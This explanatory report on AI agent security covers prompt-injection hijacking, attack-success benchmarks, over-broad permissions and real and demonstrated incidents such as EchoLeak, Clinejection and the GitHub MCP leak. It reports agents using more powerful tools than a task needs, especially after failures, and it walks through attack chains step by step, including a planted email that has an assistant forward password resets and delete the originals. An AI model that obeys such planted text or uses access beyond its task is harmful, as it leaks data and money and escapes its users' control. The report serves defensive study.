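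The comparison fits the caller less well. Tymshare's customer had an account and ran the compiler himself, so the operating system could have checked his permissions. The assistant's real caller is the manager, and her permissions do cover sending the contract. The stranger's email is only a document, with no account or permissions to check. To know when to stop using the manager's permissions, the assistant would have to recognise that the idea of sending the contract came from the email, and a model that recognised this would probably not have made the mistake. Software outside the model would have to track where each piece of text came from.

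The confusion also differs in kind from Hardy's, which he could trace to a specific change. A programmer looking for the fault in the assistant would find an enormous number of numerical weights, the same ones it used to handle ten emails sensibly before failing badly on the eleventh. Retraining may make the mistake rarer, but no one can read the new weights and confirm that it has gone. David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In his view, designers can fix a classical confused deputy, but with a language model they can only make the mistake less likely and less harmful.

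Capabilities would also help less here than at Tymshare, where they would have worked because the customer specified the exact file. People use agents largely to avoid specifying everything. The manager asks for "the overnight complaints" and leaves the assistant to find them and, if she wants replies, to fill in the addresses. Narrow capabilities do limit the damage, since an assistant whose only capability was to read one folder couldn't have sent the contract. But wherever the user leaves a choice to the model, the text it reads can influence that choice.

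### How often hijacking works in tests

AgentDojo, which researchers at ETH Zurich released in 2024, became a leading tool for measuring how often agents make this mistake. It simulates four settings (an office workspace, travel booking, Slack messaging and online banking) and gives the agent tools for each. In every test, the agent gets a legitimate task from its user and comes across planted text meant to divert it to a harmful one. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task.

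In its January 2025 study, CAISI used AgentDojo to test an agent that ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the best models at resisting hijacking. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI then worked with red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) from the UK AI Security Institute to write new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of the office tasks and measured them on the rest, so an attack couldn't score well just by being tailored to the tasks used to develop it. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings without being adapted.

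Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, but the jump from 11% to 81% is a good reason to be careful with newer figures. The 11% came from known attacks, while a real attacker can write new ones. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found the same pattern in *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), which tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules). Most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks tailored to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

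CAISI tested five attacker goals separately, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting the user's five largest files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%. The file theft succeeded much less often, but getting the agent to download and run a malicious program had a high success rate. The average understates how serious this second result is, because a program running on the user's computer can launch further attacks.

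CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* appeared about a year later. The security company Gray Swan had invited the public to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, and more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts. They hijacked every model at least once, which is unsurprising given so many attempts. The differences between models are more informative. Some were hijacked far more often than others, and the more capable models weren't consistently more resistant.

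The competition also showed that some families of attack worked across many models and many kinds of task. An attack that beat a resistant model was particularly likely to work on a weaker one, but the reverse wasn't true. An attacker who doesn't know which model a shop uses can therefore develop an attack on the most resistant model available and expect it to work fairly widely.

Models have improved a lot since then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for the company's flagship in September 2026, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra. Some results come from OpenAI's own automated tests. Others come from Gray Swan, which used 1,810 attacks from its competitions earlier in the year, designed to make agents steal or destroy data, compromise systems or move money. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's figure for a sibling model.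 VentureBeat's figures for Anthropic come from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which the company has since replaced several times.

OpenAI publishes the share of attacks in its own tests that a model resists. The table shows the share that succeed.

| Model | Test | Attacker's tries | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own | One | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's own | One | 2.87% |
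| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's attacks | Up to 15 | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's attacks | Up to 15 | 27.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface, no safeguards | One | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface, no safeguards | Up to 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface, with safeguards | Up to 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, no safeguards | Up to 200 | 0% |

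The 0.21% figure probably makes GPT-6 Astra look more resistant than it is. OpenAI uses the same automated attacker, GPT-Red, to train its models and to run these tests, so the model may have learned to resist GPT-Red's style in particular. OpenAI has also dropped two older injection tests because recent models score so well on them that the results are no longer very informative.

Gray Swan's figures are better evidence because the attacks come from outside OpenAI. But the figures cover only known attacks, which people wrote for competitions in the first months of 2026, well before OpenAI released Astra. The 8.5% is therefore more comparable to CAISI's 11% than to its 81%, and red-teamers who worked on Astra directly might well succeed more often. The fall from 27.0% to 8.5% is still a large improvement on the same set of attacks.

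OpenAI found an even larger difference in a test with a simulated message board. The agent had a browsing task but could reach only the board, which was full of posts urging it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the posts' instructions in 52% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none, though Astra interacted with the board in 27%. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour, so the 52% figure does not show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

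The risk also depends on which model a company picks and what it uses the model for. If OpenAI measured Sol and Astra in the same way, attacks succeed almost fourteen times as often against Sol as against Astra. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 always failed in the coding test but succeeded within 200 tries in most of the graphical-interface scenarios. A company that looked only at the coding result would badly underestimate the risk from an agent that clicks through web pages.

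### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

A success rate of 1% sounds safe enough until the attacker tries again. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 1% and *n* = 200, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.99^200, or about 13%, so the attacker has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. The table shows the same calculation for other rates, including the two from OpenAI's tests.

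| Success rate per try | Within 10 tries | Within 200 tries | Within 1,000 tries | Tries for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 7 |
| 2.87% (GPT-6 Sol) | 25% | 99.7% | Almost 100% | 24 |
| 1% | 10% | 87% | Almost 100% | 69 |
| 0.21% (GPT-6 Astra) | 2% | 34% | 88% | 330 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 18% | 63% | 693 |

Two hundred attempts isn't many when each one is an email, because the shop has to accept mail from strangers and the sender loses almost nothing when an attempt fails. Cutting the success rate to a tenth means the attacker needs about ten times as many emails. That is a real obstacle for someone who writes them by hand, but automation makes it a small one.

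The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, but the Opus 4.6 results show that real attempts are neither. At 17.8% per try, independent attempts would pass 78% after eight tries and be practically certain to succeed by the 200th. In the test, attackers needed 200 tries to reach 78.6%. CAISI also found that repetition helped less than the formula predicts. When it repeated its five attacks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, while just two independent tries at 57% would have given 82%.

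The most likely explanation is that the scenarios differ. Attempts succeed almost immediately in some and almost never in others, so after the first few tries, most of the remaining attempts are in scenarios where they are unlikely to succeed. Accounting for this requires applying the formula to each scenario with its own *p* and averaging the results, which gives a lower figure than applying it once to the average *p*.

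Suppose, as an extreme case, that one shop in a hundred has an agent that always falls for a certain email and the other ninety-nine have agents that never do. The average success rate is 1%. An attacker who sends the email 200 times to one randomly chosen shop still has only a 1% chance of success, because the repeats add nothing. If he sends it once to each of 200 randomly chosen shops, his chance of reaching at least one vulnerable agent is about 87%, as the formula predicts. A single shop is therefore safer from repeated attempts than the formula suggests, but an attacker who will accept any victim gets nearly the full benefit of making many attempts.

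The same reasoning gives a rough ceiling for GPT-6 Astra. If all of Gray Swan's scenarios were equally vulnerable, 8.5% within 15 tries would mean about 0.6% per try and about 69% within 200. Since the scenarios almost certainly differ in vulnerability, the true 200-try figure for repeats of the same attacks should be lower, perhaps much lower.

Attackers can exceed that ceiling by learning from their failures. In the formula, the 200th attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first, but a person who sees how the agent replied to one message can improve the next. David C expects most attackers to need several rounds to refine an attack, so he advises companies to watch for failed tool calls, which may reveal an attempt early. A company that notices the tenth attempt and blocks the sender makes *n* much smaller.

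The programmer Simon Willison describes an experiment in which an agent resisted attacks better than these calculations might suggest. People emailed an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to try to make it reveal a secret, and nobody had succeeded after 6,000 attempts. If the attempts were independent and equally good, we could be 95% confident that the success rate was below about 0.05% per attempt. The attempts cost $500 in model use, and Google suspended the account because of the volume of mail, so attacks on this scale against one mailbox are easy to notice.

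The agent in that experiment had an easier job than the refund agent. Its instructions told it never to reveal credentials, run commands or send data elsewhere because of anything in an email. The shop can't give its agent an equally simple rule about refunds, because the agent's job is to pay out money in response to emails. Willison thinks the AI companies' training has made injection much harder, but he still advises against deploying an agent where a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

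## How the breadth of access sets the size of the damage

A company that can't rule out a hijacking can still limit what one would cost. The simplest model of the risk is

expected loss = *p* × *H*

where *p* is the chance that something steers the agent wrongly during some period and *H* is the harm its credentials then allow.

Suppose the refund agent has a 2% chance of being hijacked in a year. If its payment key can send any payment from an account holding £200,000, the expected loss is up to £4,000 a year. Now suppose the key can only issue refunds, the payment company caps them at £1,000 a day, and the shop checks the account every evening. The expected loss falls to £20. A better model alone would have to cut the chance of hijacking from 2% to 0.01% to achieve the same reduction.

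The shop can lower *p* somewhat by choosing a more resistant model or giving the agent less text from strangers. But nobody can yet bring *p* to zero, and a new attack can raise it. The shop itself sets *H* when it grants access.

The model's average does not show the worst case, and a shop that could absorb £4,000 every year might not survive losing £200,000 once. *p* and *H* are also not fully independent, because an agent with more access gives attackers more reason to target it.

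### The lethal trifecta

The best-known account of how agent capabilities become dangerous in combination is *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025). The trifecta is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An agent with all three can read a stranger's instruction, fetch private data and send it to the stranger. If any of the three is missing, that leak can't happen.

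One OAuth grant gives the support manager's email assistant all three, because her mailbox holds the supplier contract, anyone can email her, and the assistant can send mail. Other outward channels are easier to overlook. Willison points out that a tool can carry data out if it can load an image from the web or show the user a link to click. AI companies have usually fixed reported leaks by closing the channel, but they can't do this for a user who combines tools from several makers.

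In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) describe the trifecta as a property of an agent's combined access rather than of any single call. A manager who approves tools one at a time can therefore make a sensible decision about each and still end up with a dangerous agent.

The number of possible leaks also grows by multiplication. Suppose the shop's agent reads three untrusted sources (customer emails, product reviews and supplier invoices). It can open four private stores (the mailbox, the customer database, the contracts folder and payroll) and has three outward channels (email, web requests and a chat shared with suppliers). Each combination of a source, a store and a channel is one path for a leak, so this agent has 36.

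| Untrusted sources | Private stores | Outward channels | Leak paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 36 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 48 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

A fourth channel, such as sharing documents by link, adds 12 paths because it works with every source and every store. But 36 paths don't create twelve times the potential damage of 3, because one hijacked session could leak everything in all four stores through a single channel. The count is more useful for judging how many combinations the shop has to consider and how much it would help to remove a source, store or channel entirely.

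Access also tends to grow without anyone deciding that it should. According to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), almost all programs that connect agents to MCP servers switch on new tools automatically when a server adds them. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, reports that new features bring new permissions, which nobody revokes when the features are removed. An attacker who manipulates the agent gets the combined permissions of all its tools.

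Parkinson and colleagues give an example from GitHub, where developers keep code in repositories. A user asks a coding agent to summarise the open issues in one repository, which takes two read-only tools. If the user logged in with an older type of GitHub token that has the broad "repo" scope, the agent gets about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and can use them on any repository the user can access. With 50 repositories, the agent has up to 2,000 combinations of tool and repository for a task that needs two.

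The trifecta covers only leaks. An attacker can get a fraudulent refund without access to private data, or delete files without a way to send data out. Untrusted text and one powerful tool are enough for those harms.

### Credentials that lead to other credentials

An agent's reach is everything its credentials let it read, change or send, including whatever it can open with other credentials it finds. Mailboxes, code repositories and vaults can hold such credentials, so a permission that looks narrow may give the agent a very wide reach.

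Suppose the support manager's assistant has the modify scope, and a stranger knows which company hosts the shop's website. An attack could go like this:

1. **Planting the instruction.** The stranger emails the assistant, asking it to forward password-reset messages to him and delete the originals. Willison uses almost the same email as an example.
2. **Requesting a reset.** He enters the manager's address on the hosting company's "forgot password" page, and the company emails her a link.
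3. **Forwarding.** The assistant sends him the link and moves the original to the trash.
4. **Logging in.** He sets a new password and opens the hosting account, where the website's configuration file contains the database password and the payment key.
5. **Using what he found.** He copies the customer database and sends himself money.

The manager approved access to one mailbox, but the assistant could also reach the hosting account, the customer database and the payment account. Revoking the assistant's access after step 4 wouldn't help, because the stranger no longer needs it. The hosting company could have stopped him by also requiring a code from the manager's phone.

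Coding agents carry the same risk because developers often leave keys in the files the agents work on. Willison describes a demonstration by the security company PromptArmor in which hidden text on a web page led Google's Antigravity coding tool to collect credentials from the user's workspace and send them out through a browser.

An operator can work out an agent's reach by listing everything its credentials give access to, looking there for more credentials, adding what those give access to, and repeating until nothing new turns up. The list will probably be incomplete. Parkinson and colleagues note that a system that issues credentials can measure only the access it has issued, and will miss tokens that tools have stored for their own use.

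### Speed, running time and shared keys

How much of the possible harm happens depends partly on how fast the agent works. A clerk who wrongly issued a £40 refund every minute would cost the shop £2,400 in an hour. An agent that issued one every two seconds would cost it £72,000. Checking the account every evening is a reasonable precaution against the clerk but a poor one against the agent, unless the payment company also enforces a limit. Parkinson and colleagues observe that a disclosure can take seconds, so leaks leave even less time to react.

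A long-running agent reads more untrusted text, which raises *p*, and it may also keep access it no longer needs. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes coding agents that need a file for one step and can still change it long after that step ends. Revoking access doesn't remove what the agent has already read, so Parkinson and colleagues treat a session as containing private data until the agent's whole context is gone, even if its permission to read that data expired earlier.

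Sharing one key among many agents greatly raises the expected loss. Suppose a company has ten agents, each with a 1% chance of being hijacked in a year, and each agent's own job puts £10,000 at risk. With separate keys, the expected loss is 10 × 1% × £10,000, or £1,000. If all ten share a key that covers every job, hijacking any one of them puts £100,000 at risk. The chance of at least one hijacking is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%, so the expected loss is about £9,600. An attacker can also choose the weakest agent and still gain access to all ten jobs.

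### How much excess access agents have

To measure excess access, researchers first have to decide what a task needs. They do this in very different ways, which explains much of the disagreement between their results.

*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the most direct test of over-privilege. The researchers examined 68,312 agent skills from public marketplaces and looked for actions that seemed to go beyond each skill's stated purpose. They then generated user requests and ran each skill with and without the suspicious action. An action counted as excessive if the request didn't authorise it or if the task succeeded without it. By this test, 6,590 skills (9.6%) were over-privileged. One of them, which charts a user's hours of focused work, also sent the report to an outside Telegram account and collected the computer's command history.

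The 9.6% may be somewhat high. Wu and colleagues checked their method on 200 hand-labelled skills, half of them over-privileged, and it did well. But over-privileged skills are much rarer in the marketplaces, so false alarms would make up a larger share of the skills flagged there. If the method wrongly flagged 3% of the clean skills, roughly 1,900 of the 6,590 flagged skills would be false alarms.

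*Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu et al., 2026) searched coding agents' configuration files in 2,660 public GitHub repositories for settings that approve a broad class of commands in advance, such as permission to run any Python program. It found these approvals in the agent's general settings in 2.5% of the repositories and in skills in 3.8%. The study covers only public files, so a developer's private settings could be much looser. It also doesn't establish that any particular approval was broader than its owner needed.

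Evidence on MCP servers mostly concerns what they can do and who can use them. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2,562 MCP applications and found that 1,438 used network functions and 1,237 used system resources. These figures don't measure unnecessary access, since a weather tool, for example, has to use the network.

Missing authentication is a clearer fault. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) found that 40.55% of about 7,973 live servers exposed their tools without authentication. Giving an agent a narrow token does little good if the server accepts requests from anyone. *Exposed by Design* (2026) found that 91.8% of 414 servers lacked OAuth, but that higher figure includes servers that use API keys or fixed tokens instead.

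*OAuthHub* (2026) examined 62 Google Workspace apps and found that most requested OAuth access to read and change all data of a given type while needing only a small part of it. The researchers couldn't see the apps' code, so they used each app's description to infer what it needed.

In *Lost in Permissions*, Longo, Verna and colleagues (2026) compared 1,069 Microsoft 365 apps with others that served similar purposes and found unusual permissions in 139 (13%). Some of the 139 may have had too few permissions rather than too many, and if every calendar app asks for too much, none of them stands out. Both studies cover apps in general, not just AI agents.

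Companies that sell security products report much higher numbers. Three of these numbers come from Obsidian Security's *Least Privilege for AI Agents* (2026), Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) and the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), a survey that the identity company Aembit paid for and helped write.

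| Claim | Source | Sample | What counted as excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of agents have too much access, and the average agent has about 10 times what it needs | Obsidian Security | Not given | Not given |
| 96% of permissions go unused | Oso | 2.4 million workers over 90 days | Any permission the worker didn't use in that time |
| 74% say agents often get more access than necessary | Cloud Security Alliance | 228 IT and security professionals | The respondent's opinion |

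Obsidian's figure deserves little weight because nobody can check it without knowing which agents the company counted and how it decided how much access they needed. The Cloud Security Alliance's figure is useful evidence that professionals think the problem is common, but it doesn't measure the agents themselves.

Oso has the best data of the three, but they describe employees. They matter for agents that inherit an employee's account, because Oso reports that 31% of workers can change or delete sensitive data. Oso's definition can understate excess access, since a worker who opens one customer record out of 500 has "used" the permission to read all of them. It can also overstate the excess. An accountant may need to export the ledger once a year, and that permission would count as excess in most 90-day periods.

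Excess access was also common before agents. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study that found that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows, which are ordinary automated scripts, had too many permissions. Agents often use the same accounts, so they are probably not much better. But none of these studies measured excess access in a representative sample of working agents, so Obsidian's 90% could be about right or badly wrong.

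Unneeded permissions matter more when an agent holds them, because it may use them even without an attacker. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 544 simulated tasks, each with six tools that could do the job, three narrow and three more powerful. Six models used a more powerful tool unnecessarily in over 30% of tasks, while the best stayed below 10%.

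Failures made agents more likely to choose powerful tools. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose one immediately in 5 tasks, in 13 after one narrow tool failed, and in 35 after two failed. Newer models may be more careful, but a temporary network error is a poor reason for an agent to start using administrator access.

### The case for broad access

A useful assistant needs a lot of access, which makes the obvious advice, to give agents less, hard to follow. The support manager might ask for a summary of complaints on Monday, a reply to the kettle supplier on Tuesday and a new courier booking on Wednesday. She got an assistant partly so that she wouldn't have to plan these tasks in advance. Parkinson and colleagues make the same point about their GitHub example. A token that could only read one repository would have been safe for summarising issues, but the user's next task is to fix some code, which requires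 write permission.

Booth and colleagues leave open how to establish least privilege for an agent whose needs are unpredictable. Later research suggests that this is hard even for a single known task. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports results from AuthBench, a test in which models must work out what permissions a task needs before starting it. Leading models both left out access the task needed and included access it didn't.

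Some tasks have no single smallest set of permissions. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, generated tasks from the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. Xu calls a grant minimal if it is sufficient for the task and no other sufficient grant allows only part of what it allows. Around 30% of tasks in Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365 data, had two or more minimal grants, compared with 3.2% of Google's.

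An app that needs to read the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, can use either of two scopes. One allows 286 operations, 144 of which change something, and the other allows 565, 61 of which change something. The better choice depends on whether the company is more worried about leaks or about damage. Minimal grants for the same task can also differ greatly in size. For managing projects in Firebase, Google's app-building service, one allows 248 operations and another allows 12,247.

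Restrictions also lowered the success rate and raised the running cost of all 12 coding agents tested in *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026). The agents attempted 89 tasks, first without restrictions and then under a strict policy that allowed only listed network destinations, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator rights. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell by 18.3 percentage points. Grok 4.5's fell by 7.1 points, but its cost rose by 167.3%. Seven of the tasks became impossible. These effects may be larger than a typical company would see, because the tasks come from a benchmark that normally lets agents act without restrictions in their container.

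An operator could instead start with narrow access and have the agent ask for more, but users may approve the requests without reading them carefully. Parkinson and colleagues cite one company's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests, though most of those requests may have been reasonable.

### Granting access per task or splitting it

No fixed list of permissions suits every task, but an operator can grant permissions task by task. The assistant can have permission to read complaints on Monday and to write to the supplier on Tuesday. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that this is easier for agents than for people, because an agent's task arrives as text and software can work out the permissions when it assigns the work. The evaluation found this feasible. The main attraction of the approach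 is that an agent can't misuse a credential it never received, however capable the agent or clever the attack.

Parkinson and colleagues propose a version in which the agent borrows extra access for a limited time and can see how much of a budget each permission would use. In their simulated example, an agent fixing a failed build first reads the code, then requests write access and gives it back after 6 minutes. Requesting everything at the start would have kept write access open for 20 minutes. They chose the numbers to illustrate the design, and it is not known whether real models would respond sensibly to such a budget.

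Per-task access depends on judging correctly what the task needs, and AuthBench shows that models often misjudge this. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also warns that a manipulated prompt could make the system grant more than the user intended. The software that sets permissions should therefore decide them from the manager's request, before the agent reads any emails.

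The shop could also split its agent's access among four agents, each with the same three untrusted sources but only one private store and one outward channel. Each agent would have 3 leak paths, so the total would fall from 36 to 12, and an attacker who hijacked one agent would get one store instead of four.

This works only if the agents have separate permissions. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and found that sub-agents inherit their parent's permissions, so handing work to a sub-agent doesn't reduce the access it runs with. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) identifies the same gap in coding agents, where one policy covers the whole task, and proposes separate permissions for each agent.

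Splitting also makes the work slower and more awkward. If a complaint involves both a customer's order and the supplier contract, two agents have to cooperate. The handover takes extra model calls and may lose important details. It may also pass along the stranger's instructions, which can then hijack the next agent too.

Parkinson and colleagues' design applies Meta's Rule of Two, which warns against combining all the dangerous ingredients in one session. They accept that the design would block some legitimate work. For example, a developer who wanted an agent to move private code into a public repository would need special approval or a trusted step that cleans the code first. A company that splits its agents should count these delays and wrongly blocked tasks as well as the attacks it prevents, or its staff may go back to one agent with access to everything.

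### Harm inside a narrow scope

Even a narrow credential leaves room for harm. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) gives the example of an agent with a spending limit of $500 per transaction. If the user tells it to pay $100, a payment of $499 is within the limit but still unacceptable. An OAuth scope has the same weakness, since it doesn't fix the amount or the recipient.

The refund agent's improved key could only issue refunds, up to £1,000 a day. A fraudster who took £900 a day would stay under the limit, and if nobody compared the refunds with real orders, he would have £27,000 after 30 days. The limit still reduced the risk, because with the original key the shop could have lost £200,000 in one afternoon.

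Some harms depend little on the breadth of access. Permission to send one email to one supplier is very narrow, but that email could cancel the shop's kettle contract. Parkinson and colleagues recommend either forbidding actions that can't be undone or requiring approval every time.

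## Attacks that used an agent's access

Most of the detailed accounts of attacks on agents come from researchers who staged the attacks to show what was possible. Among the best-documented cases, Cline and Salesloft Drift had real victims, while EchoLeak and the attacks on GitHub's MCP server and OpenAI's Codex were demonstrations. Moltbook exposed its agents' keys to anyone on the internet, which was a leak rather than an attack.

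### An email that Copilot read

Microsoft 365 Copilot is a chatbot that answers employees' questions. It searches the employee's mailbox, files, Teams chats and internal company sites, then gives the model the relevant passages. Outsiders can't talk to Copilot, but they can add text to a mailbox it searches by emailing an employee who uses it.

In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research arm of a company that sells protection for AI applications, told Microsoft that an outsider could use such an email to steal data. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes how the attack worked:

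1. **Arrival.** The outsider emails an employee. The planted instructions read as if they were meant for her and never mention AI, so Microsoft's filter for such attacks lets them through.
2. **Retrieval.** The employee later asks Copilot about some ordinary office matter. The email covers many such topics, so Copilot is likely to retrieve it.
3. **Collection.** The model follows the instructions and picks out the most sensitive information in its context.
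4. **Leak.** Copilot's answer includes an image whose web address contains that information. The employee's browser tries to load the image, and the request carries the data out.

Microsoft had tried to prevent the last step. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, and the browser loaded images only from an approved list of sites. The researchers found a link format that Copilot did not remove, and a Microsoft service on the approved list that would forward a request to another server.

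The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. The email could also contain an instruction not to cite it, so Copilot's answer would give her no hint of what had happened.

The user's browser sent the data, so Copilot needed no permission to send anything. An administrator who checked Copilot's permissions for a way to send data out would have missed this route. Ravia says that, as far as Aim Labs knows, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. His description of the model's role matches Hardy's confused deputy.

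One successful attack would have leaked material from one conversation rather than the whole mailbox. That material could still include the chat history and any document Copilot had fetched to answer the question.

Microsoft finished patching the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, in May 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), and Aim Labs published its findings in June. Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers. *EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study, calls the attack the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. It was real-world in the sense that Copilot was a widely used product, but the only known attackers were the researchers.

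### A public issue and a private repository

Anyone with a GitHub account can post an "issue", a bug report or request, on a public code repository. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025) showed that an issue could lead somebody else's agent to leak private code.

In the demonstration, a user with one public and one private repository had connected Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop app, to GitHub through GitHub's official MCP server. The attacker posted an issue with planted instructions on the public repository. When the agent read the issue, it fetched data from the private repository and leaked it.

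According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, the agent could reach the private repository because the server worked through the user's own account. The attack didn't exploit a bug in the server.

DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that the researchers called the problem architectural. A developer could stop the attack by checking each action before approving it, but the researchers suspected that many developers choose "always allow". BeyondMachines' *GitHub AI integration allows attackers to access private repository data* (2025) advises users to give the agent access only to the repositories it needs.

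In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that its MCP server would scan tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as keys and tokens. This blocks the most dangerous kind of leak, in which the attacker gets a credential he can use elsewhere. It does much less to protect private source code or a customer list, which a scanner for keys is not designed to detect.

The same pattern appeared again more than a year after the first demonstration. *Prompt Injection Flaw Leaked Private Code via GitHub* (Cross, 2026) describes GitLost, a July 2026 demonstration by Noma Security against GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which run agents automatically when something happens in a repository. The agent had standing read access to every public and private repository in an organisation, so an instruction planted in an issue on any public repository could expose the private ones. The agent refused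 the planted instruction at first, but complied after the researchers added a single word.

### How a stranger could publish Cline

Cline is an open-source coding agent with millions of installations. In December 2025, its developers set up another agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, to sort issues posted to Cline's GitHub repository. Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger this agent by opening an issue, and the agent could run commands on the temporary machine that handled the job.

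According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the GitHub token let the agent read the code and write on issues, but not change the code. The job also held an Anthropic API key, which somebody could have stolen and used to run up a bill.

The larger danger came from a cache, a store of files that automated jobs reuse to save time. The issue-sorting agent shared one with the job that published a new test version of Cline every night. The security researcher Adnan Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, worked out where this could lead:

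1. A stranger opens an issue with planted instructions in its title.
2. The agent follows them and runs a program the stranger chose.
3. The program replaces files in the shared cache.
4. The nightly job loads those files, which lets the stranger's code run beside the tokens that publish Cline.
5. The stranger copies the tokens and publishes his own version of Cline.

Khan tested the planted instructions on a copy of the repository, and the agent followed them every time. He also found that the nightly tokens could publish full releases, because two of the marketplaces tied tokens to the publisher and Cline used one package for both kinds of release on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code.

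He reported the problem privately on 1 January 2026 and followed up several times without getting it fixed. He published it on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes.

Cline then replaced its publishing tokens, but its staff deleted the wrong npm token. The deletion appeared to have worked because npm's management page showed no active tokens. The next day, somebody wrote anonymously to Khan, claiming to have working Cline credentials. Khan told Cline, which assured him that it had revoked them all.

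On 17 February, somebody used the surviving token to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. Cline published a clean version and revoked the right token about eight hours later. The harm was small because OpenClaw is a legitimate program and the rest of the package was unchanged. Endor Labs also rated the impact as low in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*. With the same token, the attacker could have published a version that stole the keys from the computer of every developer who installed it.

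LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of about 4,000 downloads. Probably fewer than 4,000 people were affected, since automated systems also download packages and one developer may download the same package several times.

Planted text probably started the attack, but this is not certain. Khan found signs of tampering with the cache between 31 January and 3 February. He calls the issue-sorting agent the most obvious way in but says it is unclear whether the intruder used it. Cline's post-mortem gives that route as the explanation. If that is right, the attack began as misuse, when the agent ran a stranger's program, and became theft when the intruder copied the tokens.

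### Demonstrations in late 2026

Nine months later, a similar attack targeted the agent that labels issues for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Worty and Madder (2026) describe it in *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*. The attack started with planted text, as the attack on Cline probably did, and also used a poisoned cache to get from the issue agent towards the published package.

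OpenAI's agent ran in a sandbox, so the researchers also had to escape from it and read secrets from a running program's memory, which made the attack longer and harder but did not stop it. Worty and Madder published their work through Depi, which sells security for software supply chains, so they had a commercial reason to look for such a flaw. But OpenAI left a route like this open even after the Cline case, so smaller companies probably have too.

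In October 2026, Zenity Labs demonstrated an attack called AgentCorruption on a platform for running agents on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. According to ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026), a summary of a news report, the researchers got one public agent to reveal the temporary credentials of the machine it ran on. By default, those credentials gave access to every other agent in the same account and region. An attacker could read the other agents' private conversations, download their code, steal their stored credentials, and alter their long-term memory to keep influencing them in later sessions.

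### Salesloft Drift and the stolen tokens

The largest case on record, which required no planted text, involved Drift, a chat agent owned by Salesloft that businesses put on their websites to talk to visitors. Many businesses connected Drift to Salesforce, the system where they kept customer records, so Salesloft held OAuth tokens for hundreds of companies.

Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* gives the findings of Mandiant, the Google-owned firm that investigated. Intruders got into Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025 and copied code from it. They then entered Drift's cloud environment and took Drift customers' tokens. In its final summary, Mandiant adds that the intruders used GitHub access tokens to search for secrets and stole secrets kept in environment variables.

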